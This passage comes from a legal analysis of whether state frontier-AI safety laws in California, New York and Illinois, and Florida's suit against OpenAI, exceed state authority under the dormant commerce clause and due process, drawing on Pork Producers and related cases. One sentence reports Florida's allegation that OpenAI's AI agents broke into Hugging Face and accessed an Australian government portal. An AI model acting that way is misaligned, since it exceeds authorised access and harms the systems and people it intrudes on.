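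Triumph won, but Young removed only the exemption and left the rest of the law in force, so Massachusetts ended up with a stricter rule. Triumph then argued that federal meat inspection law displaced the state law without the exemption, and lost that argument.

The academic research exemption in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only universities and colleges "in New York State". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption.

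Suppose Columbia, in New York, and Stanford, in California, each trained a model for academic research that exceeded the computing threshold, and put it online. Both universities have revenue well above $500 million. Stanford would have to write a safety framework and register with the state before releasing the model in New York, while Columbia would not. A public university such as Berkeley might also avoid these requirements, because the act's definition of a "person" appears to cover only nongovernmental bodies. New York could not explain the different treatment of Columbia and Stanford by saying that academic research is less dangerous than commercial development, because that would be equally true at both.

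The state's better defence is that universities doing research are not competing in a commercial market. This may not be enough, because the Supreme Court has applied the rule against discrimination to charities. In Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison (1997), it struck down a Maine property tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly Maine residents. Universities also compete for staff, students and research money.

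New York has a stronger argument for separately exempting Empire AI, because state law created that consortium. The Court held in United Haulers Association v. Oneida-Herkimer Solid Waste Management Authority (2007) that a local government may favour a public facility if it treats all private businesses alike. But Empire AI's members include private universities, so the precedent does not fit exactly.

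The words "in New York State" in the university exemption are probably the most vulnerable in any of the three acts, but challenging them would do little for the companies that object to the acts. OpenAI is not a university, so it would have to comply even if it moved to Manhattan. A university in another state would have a better claim, but no university is known to have trained a model this large. If one sued and won, a court could remove the exemption, as Young did, or extend it to universities everywhere. The duties on commercial developers would survive in either case.

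### An AI law that would fail

If Illinois amended SB 315 to exempt developers headquartered in the state from the yearly audit, a local company that grew past $500 million in revenue would avoid an expense that its Californian competitors still had to pay. The discrimination would be in the statute's text, so a challenger would not need sales figures to prove it.

A court would almost certainly strike down the exemption, even if Illinois argued that its officials can easily visit a company in Chicago. Illinois could offer the same exemption to any developer that agreed to state inspections, wherever it was. The exemption would also undermine the law's purpose, since a dangerous model from Chicago could kill as many people as one from San Francisco.

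Illinois would do little better by exempting companies that do most of their training in Illinois data centres. A Californian company could qualify by building a data centre there, but Young rejected a similar argument in the pork case. He relied on Granholm v. Heald (2005), a Supreme Court decision on wine sales, for the rule that a state may not make out-of-state companies open a local facility to compete on equal terms.

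A rule that only auditors with offices in Illinois could conduct the audits would raise a similar problem by favouring local auditors. In Dean Milk Co. v. Madison (1951), the Court struck down a city's requirement that milk be pasteurised within five miles of the city centre. SB 315 as enacted requires auditors to be competent and independent, and an auditor from any state can meet those conditions.

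A well-advised protectionist legislature would avoid any mention of location. If Illinois had one large developer, with revenue of $1.9 billion, the state could exempt it by raising the audit threshold to $2 billion and say that the purpose was to spare medium-sized firms. As in the wine case, a challenger might respond with evidence of why the legislature chose that number and of the customers the Illinois company gained as a result.

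## How far a state law may reach beyond its borders after the pork case

A company that cannot prove discrimination may still object that a state is governing business done elsewhere. Before 2023, many courts treated this extraterritoriality objection as a separate branch of the dormant commerce clause, and a challenger could win on it without showing discrimination. After Pork Producers, a challenger can no longer win just by showing that a law has large practical effects in other states.

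Some narrower limits remain:

- A state may not tie the price of goods sold inside its borders to their price elsewhere. Courts disagree about whether a challenger must also show that the law takes away outsiders' competitive advantages.
- A state probably may not directly regulate a transaction that takes place wholly in other states between people with no connection to it. The Supreme Court has not decided which part of the Constitution forbids this.
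- A state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it happened and had no effect in the state. This limit comes mainly from the Due Process Clause, so it does not depend on any burden on commerce.

### Milk, liquor and beer

The oldest of the three price cases the pork producers cited is Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig (1935). New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price for milk. Dealers could have avoided the minimum by buying in Vermont, so the state also barred them from selling out-of-state milk unless the farmers who produced it had received the New York price. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the ban, reasoning that New York had no power to "project its legislation" into Vermont by regulating the price paid there.

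In Brown-Forman Distillers v. New York State Liquor Authority (1986), New York required distillers to affirm every month that their prices in the state were no higher than elsewhere. Once a distiller had posted its New York price, it could not offer a discount in another state that month without breaking its promise. In Healy v. Beer Institute (1989), Connecticut required a similar promise from out-of-state beer companies about their prices in neighbouring states, where many Connecticut residents went to buy cheaper beer.

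The Court struck down both laws. In Healy it wrote, in very broad terms, that a state cannot apply its law to commerce "wholly outside of the State's borders", even if that commerce affects the state, and that the "critical inquiry" is the law's practical effect. The pork producers could plausibly argue that Proposition 12 controlled pig farming in Iowa in practice.

Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion narrowed these cases by reading their language in light of their facts. New York's milk law worked like a tariff, because it took away any advantage that Vermont's farmers had from lower costs or "lusher pasturage". The liquor law forced distillers to surrender their cost advantages. Connecticut's law applied only to interstate companies and discouraged people from shopping across the border. Gorsuch concluded that all three laws were protectionist and that the Court had condemned only protectionist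 effects on other states. He had read the cases similarly as an appeals judge in 2015, when he rejected a challenge to Colorado's renewable energy rules.

His reading fits Baldwin and Healy well, but it fits Brown-Forman less well because New York's rule seemed to help the state's liquor buyers more than any local distiller. The Court said in 1986 that giving local consumers an advantage over consumers elsewhere can also be protectionism. Under that broader definition, a state with no industry to protect could still break the rule by using its market to get its residents a better price at other people's expense.

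### The Illinois takeover law

The pork producers also relied on Edgar v. MITE Corp. (1982). Illinois required anyone bidding to take over certain companies to register the offer with the state and wait 20 days, and a state official could block an offer he considered unfair. The law could apply to a bid for a company that was based and incorporated in Illinois even if none of its shareholders lived there. Illinois would then control, for example, an Ohio investor's sale of shares to a Connecticut buyer.

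Five justices struck the law down under Pike balancing because it could hinder takeover bids across the country. Four of them also reasoned that a state may not directly regulate transactions wholly outside its borders. In CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America (1987), the Court said that the four justices' reasoning had lacked a majority and was not binding. But two years later, the majority in Healy quoted that reasoning with approval.

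In his footnote on MITE, Gorsuch noted that some scholars consider the case to be about the Constitution's "horizontal separation of powers", meaning the division of authority among the states, and not about commerce. He neither adopted nor rejected that view. He said the Illinois law was different because it directly regulated transactions outside the state that involved people with no connection to Illinois. A challenger who relies on the footnote may have to show both features. The lack of connection could be difficult to show for a company that sells to people in the regulating state.

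### Drug prices in Minnesota and Illinois

The first major test came from a Minnesota law that prohibited manufacturers from excessively raising the price of generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. Generic manufacturers usually sell in bulk to national wholesalers, who resell to pharmacies. The trade group that sued had no Minnesota manufacturers among its members, and the three largest wholesalers were also from other states. Minnesota conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota.

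In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, Judge Kobes (2025) wrote for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, that Minnesota's law was probably unconstitutional. He contrasted it with a Maine drug programme that had survived a similar challenge in 2003, partly because Maine's programme, unlike Minnesota's law, did not regulate the price of any out-of-state sale. The judges held that a challenger need not show discrimination when a state controls the price of wholly out-of-state transactions, and they found the facts similar to those in MITE. They rejected Minnesota's argument that Pork Producers created a practical presumption in favour of nondiscriminatory laws, pointing out that Gorsuch had claimed to "say nothing new" about the older cases.

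The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes the ruling as one of the first major appellate decisions on extraterritoriality since *Pork Producers*. The Eighth Circuit refused to reconsider it on August 1, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). The two sides then agreed to a final judgment, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered in November (*Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, 2025).

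The Eighth Circuit's reasoning is open to criticism. Gorsuch had said the laws in the price cases "deliberately" took away outsiders' competitive advantages, and Kobes identified no such aim in Minnesota's law. Kobes also quoted Gorsuch's description of MITE without the point about people with no connection to the state. The drug manufacturers did have a connection to Minnesota, because they held licences that the state required before anyone could sell their drugs there.

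Three months later, in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2025), Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reached the opposite result and refused to block a similar Illinois law. The law forbids "unconscionable" increases in the price of certain generic drugs, such as a rise of 30% or more within a year that is also excessive by other measures, and allows penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

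She described the Illinois law as the inverse of Proposition 12, which regulated sales in California because of what producers had done in other states. The Illinois law regulated sales outside Illinois because of their effects within it. She thought this gave the manufacturers' argument "some force", but she called the Eighth Circuit's decision a misreading of Pork Producers, because the price cases condemned only protectionist laws. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, had taken the same position in 2024, in a case about New Jersey's rules for temporary workers.

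Kendall also declined to rely on MITE. Only four justices had supported the reasoning the manufacturers needed, and she thought Gorsuch's footnote cast doubt on whether that reasoning belonged to the dormant commerce clause at all. Recent Supreme Court opinions usually list just two ways to violate the clause, by discriminating or by imposing an undue burden. She left open whether the Illinois law was unconstitutional for some other reason, including under the Due Process Clause. The manufacturers had made a due process claim in their complaint but did not rely on it when they asked for an injunction.

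The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit, where Illinois filed its brief in July 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the manufacturers, summarised in its *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026). The Chamber objects that Illinois restricts a sale between two out-of-state companies because someone might eventually resell the drug in Illinois. It also argues that the extraterritoriality principle prevents destructive competition among states and protects local control. New Jersey's voters, for example, cannot vote out the Illinois legislators who regulate sales in New Jersey.

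Illinois can respond that a manufacturer would otherwise escape any price law by selling first to a wholesaler across the border. The distinction between regulating in-state and out-of-state sales can also look artificial, because Illinois might instead have banned its pharmacies from selling any drug whose wholesale price had risen too fast. That ban would have put nearly the same pressure on manufacturers while looking much more like Proposition 12. But the distinction matters to a company that wants to avoid a state's rules. A pork producer could stop selling in California, whereas a drug manufacturer may not know where its wholesaler will resell a particular shipment, so it has less control over whether Illinois law applies.

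Kendall's account of the price cases seems closer to what Gorsuch wrote. It is harder to tell whether MITE still supports the manufacturers, because Gorsuch said only that the pork case did not raise that question.

### The circuits that would hear the AI cases

Appeals over the California, New York and Illinois AI laws would go to the Ninth, Second and Seventh Circuits respectively. None of those courts has to follow the Eighth Circuit.

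The Ninth Circuit discussed the rule in *Flynt v. Bonta* (Bress, 2025). California refuses to license anyone to run a cardroom, where customers play cards against each other, if that person owns more than 1% of a casino-style business in any state. Three Californian cardroom operators complained that this stopped them from investing in casinos that were legal in other states. The court upheld the restriction because it was a condition on a licence to do business in California and did not directly regulate what happened at the out-of-state casinos. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in January 2026 (docket *No. 25-173*, 2025).

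Bress recognised that a law directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state might still be invalid. The Ninth Circuit applied an even stricter rule in Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's (2015). That case concerned a California law that gave artists 5% of the price when a California resident resold their work, even if the sale took place in New York. An enlarged panel of judges held that the seller's residence was not enough of a connection for the state to apply the law to sales elsewhere. Bress cited the decision for general principles without suggesting that Pork Producers had undermined it. The reasoning in Sam Francis could matter to SB 53 because the largest developers are based in California but do some of their work in other states.

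The Second Circuit still uses the old wording from *Healy* about a law's practical effect on commerce outside the state. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), gun companies challenged a New York law that lets the state and private parties sue them for contributing to dangerous conditions in New York, whether or not they do business there. The court repeated that wording and cited *Pork Producers* only on other points, but still upheld the law because each of its main provisions required a link to New York.

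The companies also lost because they sued before the state enforced the law against them. The Second Circuit normally treats such a suit as a facial challenge, a claim that the law is unconstitutional in every application. All of the companies shipped guns or ammunition into New York, so the state could constitutionally apply the law to at least some of their business. The judges left open a later challenge to a particular application. To bring one before enforcement, a company would have to identify specific conduct it would engage in if not for the law, rather than hypothetical cases. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal on June 15, 2026, according to its *No. 25-1026* (2026) docket.

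Another Second Circuit precedent supports state laws that rely on national figures. In VIZIO v. Klee (2018), the court rejected a challenge to a Connecticut law that charged television manufacturers for recycling based on their share of national sales. The law counted sales in other states but did not regulate those sales.

The Seventh Circuit has the precedents most favourable to a challenger. In Midwest Title Loans v. Mills (2010), it stopped Indiana from applying its lending law to loans that an Illinois company made in Illinois to Indiana residents. In Legato Vapors v. Cook (2017), it struck down parts of an Indiana law on e-cigarette liquid. The law imposed detailed requirements on out-of-state manufacturers' factories, including their sinks, cleaning products and contracts with security firms. Although the requirements applied only to manufacturers whose products reached Indiana, the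 court held that Indiana was directly regulating business in other states. The court was also concerned that the law had a protectionist purpose, but did not base its decision on that.

Legato Vapors is an obvious precedent for a developer that objects to an Illinois audit of its laboratory in another state, but it is weakened by its reasoning. Both Indiana decisions relied heavily on Baldwin and the later price cases for a rule that applied even without protectionism. In the drug case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois concluded that Pork Producers had removed the basis for that rule. The court also cited Alliant Energy v. Bie (2003), in which the Seventh Circuit had declined to follow the MITE plurality. In the drug manufacturers' appeal, the Seventh Circuit could say whether it still accepts the Indiana decisions.

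| Circuit | AI law | Current approach to out-of-state reach | Main difficulty for a challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | California's SB 53 | Practical effects are not enough; direct regulation of outside transactions may still be invalid | *Flynt* allows a state to attach conditions to in-state business |
| Second | New York's RAISE Act | Continues to use Healy's "practical effect" test | A suit before enforcement usually fails if the law has any valid application |
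| Seventh | Illinois's SB 315 | Earlier decisions bar direct regulation even without protectionism | Pork Producers may have undermined those decisions |

### Punishment and jurisdiction

The Due Process Clause forbids a state from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without a fair legal process. It also limits the conduct a state may punish. In BMW of North America v. Gore (1996), an Alabama doctor had bought a new car without being told that BMW had repainted it. A jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages. BMW had sold about 1,000 repainted cars as new across the country, but only 14 in Alabama, and many other states allowed the practice.

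In BMW v. Gore, Alabama's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million, and the U.S. Supreme Court found even that sum grossly excessive. It held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful where they took place and had no impact on Alabama or its residents. Alabama also could not use punitive damages to pressure BMW into changing its lawful practices in other states. A company can make this argument without showing a burden on interstate commerce. But the decision gives a company little protection when its conduct causes harm in the regulating state, even if it acted somewhere else.

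The Constitution separately limits when a state's courts may hear a case against an out-of-state company. In Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway (2023), decided seven weeks after Pork Producers, five justices held that Pennsylvania did not violate due process by requiring companies that registered to do business there to accept lawsuits on any subject. A Virginia man had sued a Virginia-based railway in Pennsylvania over illnesses that he blamed on work in Virginia and Ohio.

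A court can have jurisdiction over a company and still have to apply another state's law. In Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts (1985), the Supreme Court let Kansas courts hear claims from thousands of gas royalty owners around the country but barred them from applying Kansas law to claims with no significant connection to Kansas. Mallory likewise did not give Pennsylvania the power to write safety rules for workplaces in Ohio. An AI developer that has to defend itself in an Illinois court may argue on the same ground that Illinois law does not govern something it did elsewhere.

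Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote in Mallory but thought Pennsylvania's rule might violate the dormant commerce clause, an issue the Court did not decide. He named discrimination and undue burden as the two ways a law can violate the clause, as Kendall noted in the drug case. Alito's opinion suggests that a judge can take concerns about a state's reach seriously without treating extraterritoriality as a separate test.

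### Where the limit belongs

Legal scholars also disagree about whether the extraterritoriality doctrine survived the pork case. Brannon Denning's 2023 article is titled *Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause*. By contrast, Badger's *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2025) refers to the doctrine's "persistence". A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, takes a position between these. It concludes that the dormant commerce clause will no longer serve as a "Territoriality Clause", but that even Gorsuch could not give up the idea that something in the Constitution must.

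In 1987 the law professor Donald Regan argued that the limit comes from the structure of the federal system. Each state has authority over its own territory, so no state may govern another's. Gorsuch cited Regan in his footnote without adopting this view. Another scholar, Bradley Joondeph, wrote in 2024 that the Court had "glided past" the question of what the Constitution's ban on extraterritorial laws prohibits.

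The constitutional source of the limit on a state law's reach matters because Congress can authorise a law that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid, but not one that violates due process. A limit based on the structure of the federal system could also apply to noncommercial conduct, such as travelling to another state for a medical procedure, and might appeal to a judge like Justice Thomas, who doubts that the dormant commerce clause exists. A careful challenger would therefore raise commerce, due process and structural claims together, as the drug manufacturers did in their Illinois complaint.

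The Supreme Court has another case about harm that crosses state lines. Boulder, Colorado, and other local governments sued oil companies for damage from climate change under state-law claims such as nuisance and trespass. The companies argue that federal environmental laws and federal control over foreign affairs displace these claims, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026). In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the justices agreed to decide whether federal law precludes claims over interstate and international emissions, and also asked whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case yet.

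The justices heard argument on October 5, 2026, and did not expect to rule for several months, according to KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Ford considered the outcome uncertain in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (2026). Alito is not participating, so the other eight justices could split evenly and set no precedent (Climate Litigation Database, *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*).

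A ruling for the oil companies based on the Clean Air Act would have little direct effect on state AI laws. A ruling based on the Constitution's structure could matter much more, because the Court might explain when a state may apply its law to conduct outside its borders that causes harm within them. The oil companies have not asked the Court to revive the dormant commerce clause rule that it rejected in Pork Producers.

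## Whether duties on training and internal use reach too far

Proposition 12 restricted pork sales in California, so an Iowa farmer who sold none there could keep pigs in any way Iowa allowed. The frontier AI laws place duties directly on developers, and most of those duties don't depend on a sale.

Two appellate lawyers discussed this difference on the panel that Andreessen Horowitz published. Allon Kedem pointed out that a pork producer broke the law only by doing something in California, even if complying meant rebuilding barns elsewhere. Paul Mezzina then imagined a California law that banned raising pigs inhumanely if the meat later reached the state. The offence would take place on the farm in Iowa. Mezzina called this "a fundamentally different mode of regulation" and thought it would still raise serious constitutional questions.

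### The words that tie each law to its state

Only New York's act has a general territorial clause. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The central duty in California's act begins "A large frontier developer shall write, implement, comply with", and neither that sentence nor the definition of a developer mentions California.

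Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* uses nearly the same sentence, defining a frontier developer as "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model", with no limit on where that person is. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, again without mentioning Illinois. Only the registration section is limited to activity in the state. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the legislators clearly had in mind dangers that arise before any customer is involved.

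How much this wording matters depends on where the company works and whom it serves. The five cases below start with the easiest for the state.

### A developer that trains in the state

California would almost certainly win if a company with its offices and data centre in the state argued that SB 53 controls commerce elsewhere, because California would be regulating people and buildings inside its borders. The company might argue that it sells the same model in every state, so any change it makes to satisfy SB 53 reaches customers in Ohio. That may be true, but after Pork Producers, practical effects in other states are no longer enough to make a state law unconstitutional.

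The case is harder if engineers in San Francisco start and supervise a training run on computers in Texas, because it isn't obvious where the training takes place. The company could cite Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's, in which the Ninth Circuit barred California from requiring royalties on art sales in New York.

But the seller's residence was the only link to California in that case. The AI company's staff in San Francisco would choose the training data, run the safety tests and decide which safeguards to use, and California can treat those decisions as conduct in California. The state's position would be much weaker if the company gave the whole project to a team in another state and kept only its headquarters in San Francisco.

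### An outside developer that must publish a framework

Now suppose that a company does all its work in Texas and sells subscriptions to New Yorkers. New York requires it to publish a safety framework. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, object to such a duty on companies in Seattle or Austin. Their argument has three steps:

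1. People outside New York decide on the company's safety practices and carry them out.
2. The state makes the company publish information about those practices.
3. New York is therefore regulating conduct beyond its borders.

New York can accept the first two steps and deny the third. The duty to publish requires a company that has chosen to do business with New Yorkers to describe how it manages a risk to them, but does not change what the company does in Texas. States have long demanded similar information from companies that sell securities and charities that seek donations. A company that dislikes the duty can also stop serving New York.

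New York would very probably win on this point, though the company could separately argue that compelled publication violates its freedom of speech. California and Illinois would probably win too against a company with customers in the state, even though their acts don't mention in-state customers.

William Jay, the third lawyer on the a16z panel, had the narrower worry that companies would need "New York or California's permission" to act in the national market, because some of these laws require them to make a filing before releasing a model. New York's amended act largely avoids this, because a company must register only before it develops, deploys or operates a model at least partly in New York.

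The Illinois act is more open to this challenge. It requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new model, and it does not limit that duty to deployment in Illinois. A company that released a model only to Texans would still owe the report, which is hard to justify if the company does no business in Illinois.

### A rule on how to train a model

A state could go further and order the Texas company to train its models differently, for example by filtering its training data to remove research on making viruses more dangerous. None of the three acts does this. New York's original bill came closer, because it required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Perault and Ramaswamy quote it.

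The company would argue as follows:

1. It trains one model and offers the same model in every state.
2. The training data affects the whole model, so the company cannot make a version for New York without training a second one, at enormous cost.
3. New York's rule would therefore determine how the company trains the model that Texans use.
4. A state may not directly regulate what a company does in another state.

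The claim about separate versions is true of some rules but not others. A developer can filter a model's answers or change its standing instructions according to the user's location, so it could comply with many rules about a model's behaviour in one state only. It has no cheap way to limit compliance to one state when a rule covers the original training data. In Pork Producers, however, whether companies could separate their products mattered to the size of the burden, which is part of Pike balancing, and did not determine whether California was regulating outside its borders.

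The effect on Texans is also the kind of practical effect allowed under Pork Producers. State laws on defective products have similar effects. If a carmaker sells one design nationwide and a jury in one state finds it dangerous after a crash there, the company may change the design for everyone.

The result would therefore depend mostly on how the legislature wrote the rule. If New York banned selling access to models trained on the virus research, the company would break the law only by selling in New York, as with pork in California. That ban would probably survive an extraterritoriality challenge. A direct order to train every model in a certain way would be much more vulnerable, especially in the Seventh Circuit, if its decision against Indiana's rules for out-of-state e-cigarette factories is still good law.

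The duty to comply with a safety framework falls somewhere between a duty to publish one and an order on how to train a model. Developers write their own commitments and can revise them, so Illinois does not choose how anyone trains a model. But it can seek a penalty when a company breaks one of those commitments in a Texas laboratory.

The state's best defence is probably to treat the framework as a promise to the public. The Illinois General Assembly separately prohibited large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If a company told Illinois customers that it was following its framework when it wasn't, the state could penalise it for the statement that reached Illinois, without having to claim authority over the work in Texas.

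This defence is weaker for the Illinois audit. The auditors must assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer may insist that they examine sensitive material on its own premises, so the whole inspection could take place in another state. Indiana's e-cigarette law had a similar reach. Illinois can answer that its auditors only check and report, while Indiana dictated how factories operated. Still, a developer outside Illinois that wanted to challenge SB 315 might well start with the audit.

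### A model that stays inside a company elsewhere

A state has the weakest case for regulating a model that never reaches the state. A Texas oil company with more than $500 million in revenue, for example, might train a frontier model for its own engineers and have no customers, offices or staff in Illinois. As written, SB 315 would still require the company to adopt a framework, pay for a yearly audit and send Illinois regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The company would also have to report any critical safety incident to Illinois, even one that happens entirely inside the company.

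The oil company could build its argument from these points:

- Illinois is regulating the training and use of the model directly, since there is no sale to regulate.
- Neither the company nor the model has any connection to Illinois.
- Pork Producers did not approve direct regulation of outsiders who have no connection to the state.
- The company's conduct is lawful in Texas and has harmed nobody in Illinois, so a penalty would violate due process under BMW v. Gore.

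The commerce clause precedents fit this case a little awkwardly, because they mostly concern transactions, and a company using its own model isn't buying or selling anything. The due process argument fits better. On the a16z panel, Jay gave the example of Idaho fining someone who travels from Virginia to England and drinks a pint there. Whether or not the fine burdens commerce, it would be invalid because Idaho has no connection with the trip.

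Illinois would reply that a dangerous model can cause harm far from the computer that runs it. In Strassheim v. Daily (1911), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for acts outside its borders if those acts were intended to cause harm within the state and did. Recent incidents make the danger less hypothetical. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida, in its case against OpenAI, cites the company's AI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face and gaining access to an Australian government statistics portal.

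But the 1911 precedent required both intent and actual harm, and Illinois would have only a risk. If a risk were enough, any state could demand reports from every chemical plant and virus laboratory in the country. The Supreme Court has used other means to protect states from dangers across their borders. In Georgia v. Tennessee Copper (1907), it held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction against Tennessee smelters whose fumes were killing Georgia's forests. The Court decided the dispute itself rather than letting Georgia regulate the smelters.

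The oil company would probably win. A court would most likely stop Illinois from applying the act to companies like it and leave the rest of the act in force.

In a more realistic case, a company sells one model in Illinois but keeps a newer one inside its Texas laboratory, so it has a connection to Illinois, but through a different product. Kedem thought a state would still be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if it used a company's registration or employees in the state as a "hook" for regulating what the company did elsewhere.

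*Flynt v. Bonta*, by contrast, supports such duties, because the Ninth Circuit let California deny cardroom licences to people who invested in casinos in other states. Illinois could similarly require any company that offers AI to its residents to show that it has its most dangerous systems under control. State insurance regulators already require reports on risks elsewhere in an insurer's corporate group, but that comparison is imperfect because Congress has expressly authorised states to regulate insurance.

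Courts would probably uphold the duty to send Illinois a summary about the newer model, since it leaves the company free to use the model as it likes. A penalty for breaking a security commitment inside the Texas laboratory would be harder to defend, because nobody in Illinois could use the model and the commitment might never have influenced a customer there.

### Florida's request to stop OpenAI's development

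Florida has no frontier AI law like those in California, New York and Illinois, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for a more drastic measure, an order to halt ChatGPT's development. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The state alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

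On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would apply while the case continued. He summarised one of its terms as "No new model development without independent safety guardrails" (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). If the court granted the request, OpenAI would have to stop developing new models everywhere, including at sites outside Florida, until it met that condition. No ruling was public as of early December.

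OpenAI could argue that:

1. Florida's consumer protection and nuisance laws protect people in Florida.
2. OpenAI develops its models mostly in other states, where that work is lawful.
3. The ban would apply to the work itself, even if OpenAI never released the resulting models in Florida.
4. A court order is an exercise of state power, so it has to respect the same territorial limits as a statute.

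Florida's best reply is that OpenAI serves people in Florida and that the state alleges serious harm there, which would weaken a defence based on BMW v. Gore. Wheatley notes the state's claim that ChatGPT aided the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Florida can add that a court with authority over a defendant may order it to act elsewhere, such as by signing over land in another state.

That power does not determine whose law governs OpenAI's work in California or Texas. The alleged injuries in Florida came from a product OpenAI had already released there. They could justify an order about how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to Floridians, but they are much weaker grounds for controlling the development of models that no Floridian has used. If Florida could stop that work, the attorneys general of the other 49 states could each demand different safeguards before letting it continue.

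Stan reported that Uthmeier's lawyers also wrote that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such an order and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models, but a voluntary pause does not give Florida authority over training in other states. An OpenAI spokesperson told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

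Of the five cases, this ban on development is the least likely to survive. A judge might reject it without reaching the Constitution, for example because the state had not shown that Florida's consumer law allows such an order. Florida also makes the more conventional requests that the court bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety. A court could also require outside review before OpenAI offers a new model in Florida. OpenAI could still develop the model elsewhere without breaking that order, so the extraterritoriality objection would be much weaker.

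State judges will consider the request first, because a federal judge returned the lawsuit to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The federal court found it had no jurisdiction over Florida's consumer protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). OpenAI can still raise the federal Constitution as a defence in state court.

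### Should states regulate only harmful uses?

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, while states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. They conclude that laws about how companies develop models should come from Congress.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this division because it invests in AI companies, whose value could fall if states made model development slower or more expensive. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the firm's account of the law against the decisions it relies on.

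Those decisions don't make a state's power depend on whether it regulates development or use. Under Proposition 12, California could ban the sale of pork because of how farmers raised the pigs, regardless of how Californians used the meat. The Court asked what connected the law to California. A state law about AI development can have the same kind of connection if it applies to companies that offer their models to the state's residents.

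The firm also objects to thresholds based on activity in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy note that a developer could fall under New York's original bill because of what it spent on training elsewhere. In VIZIO v. Klee, the Second Circuit upheld recycling fees based on national sales, which is a fairly direct answer to this objection.

Their argument is stronger when a developer loses control of where its model goes. Many companies publish their model weights for anyone to download. Such a company might forbid use of the model in New York, but another business could offer it there anyway. The model would then be "operating" in New York, and the original developer could owe duties to a state it had tried to avoid. The Eighth Circuit accepted a similar argument from generic drug manufacturers about drugs that wholesalers resold, but the federal court in Illinois did not.

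The article appeared in September 2025, before New York rewrote its act, so some of its examples are out of date. Its main concern is start-ups, but the framework duty now applies only to large developers. MultiState notes that the final act also omits "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate larger ones. A start-up that builds on another company's model is generally not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

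As policy, the firm's proposal has some appeal, because one state's training rule could shape a product that people use in all fifty. That is a good reason for Congress to pass a national law, as Gorsuch suggested to the pork producers. But a state that fears a biological attack may have good reason to act before a harmful use occurs.

### Narrowing the acts

A court might avoid the problem of the Texas oil company by reading the acts more narrowly. Kedem suggested on the a16z panel that judges might interpret a broadly worded law as covering only products sold, used or deployed in the state. State courts have the final word on what state statutes mean, and a federal appeals court can ask the state's highest court how to read a statute before deciding the constitutional question.

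In Sullivan v. Oracle (2011), the California Supreme Court presumed that the legislature had not meant the state's unfair competition law to cover work done entirely in other states. The Illinois Supreme Court held in Avery v. State Farm (2005) that the state's consumer fraud law applied only if the events in dispute took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Under either approach, the oil company's internal model would probably fall outside the act.

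This reading would weaken California's law only slightly, since the duties on internal use would still cover the work that the largest developers do in the state. But limiting the Illinois duties to models that companies train or use in Illinois would leave those duties with almost no effect, and judges are usually reluctant to read a statute that way.

A better reading for Illinois would cover any developer that makes a frontier model available to people in the state. The legislature could also write this condition into the act, which would be safer than relying on a court to infer it. Either way, the oil company would be exempt, but a company that sold one model in Illinois would still have to report on another that it kept in Texas. Whether the state can demand that report would remain disputed.

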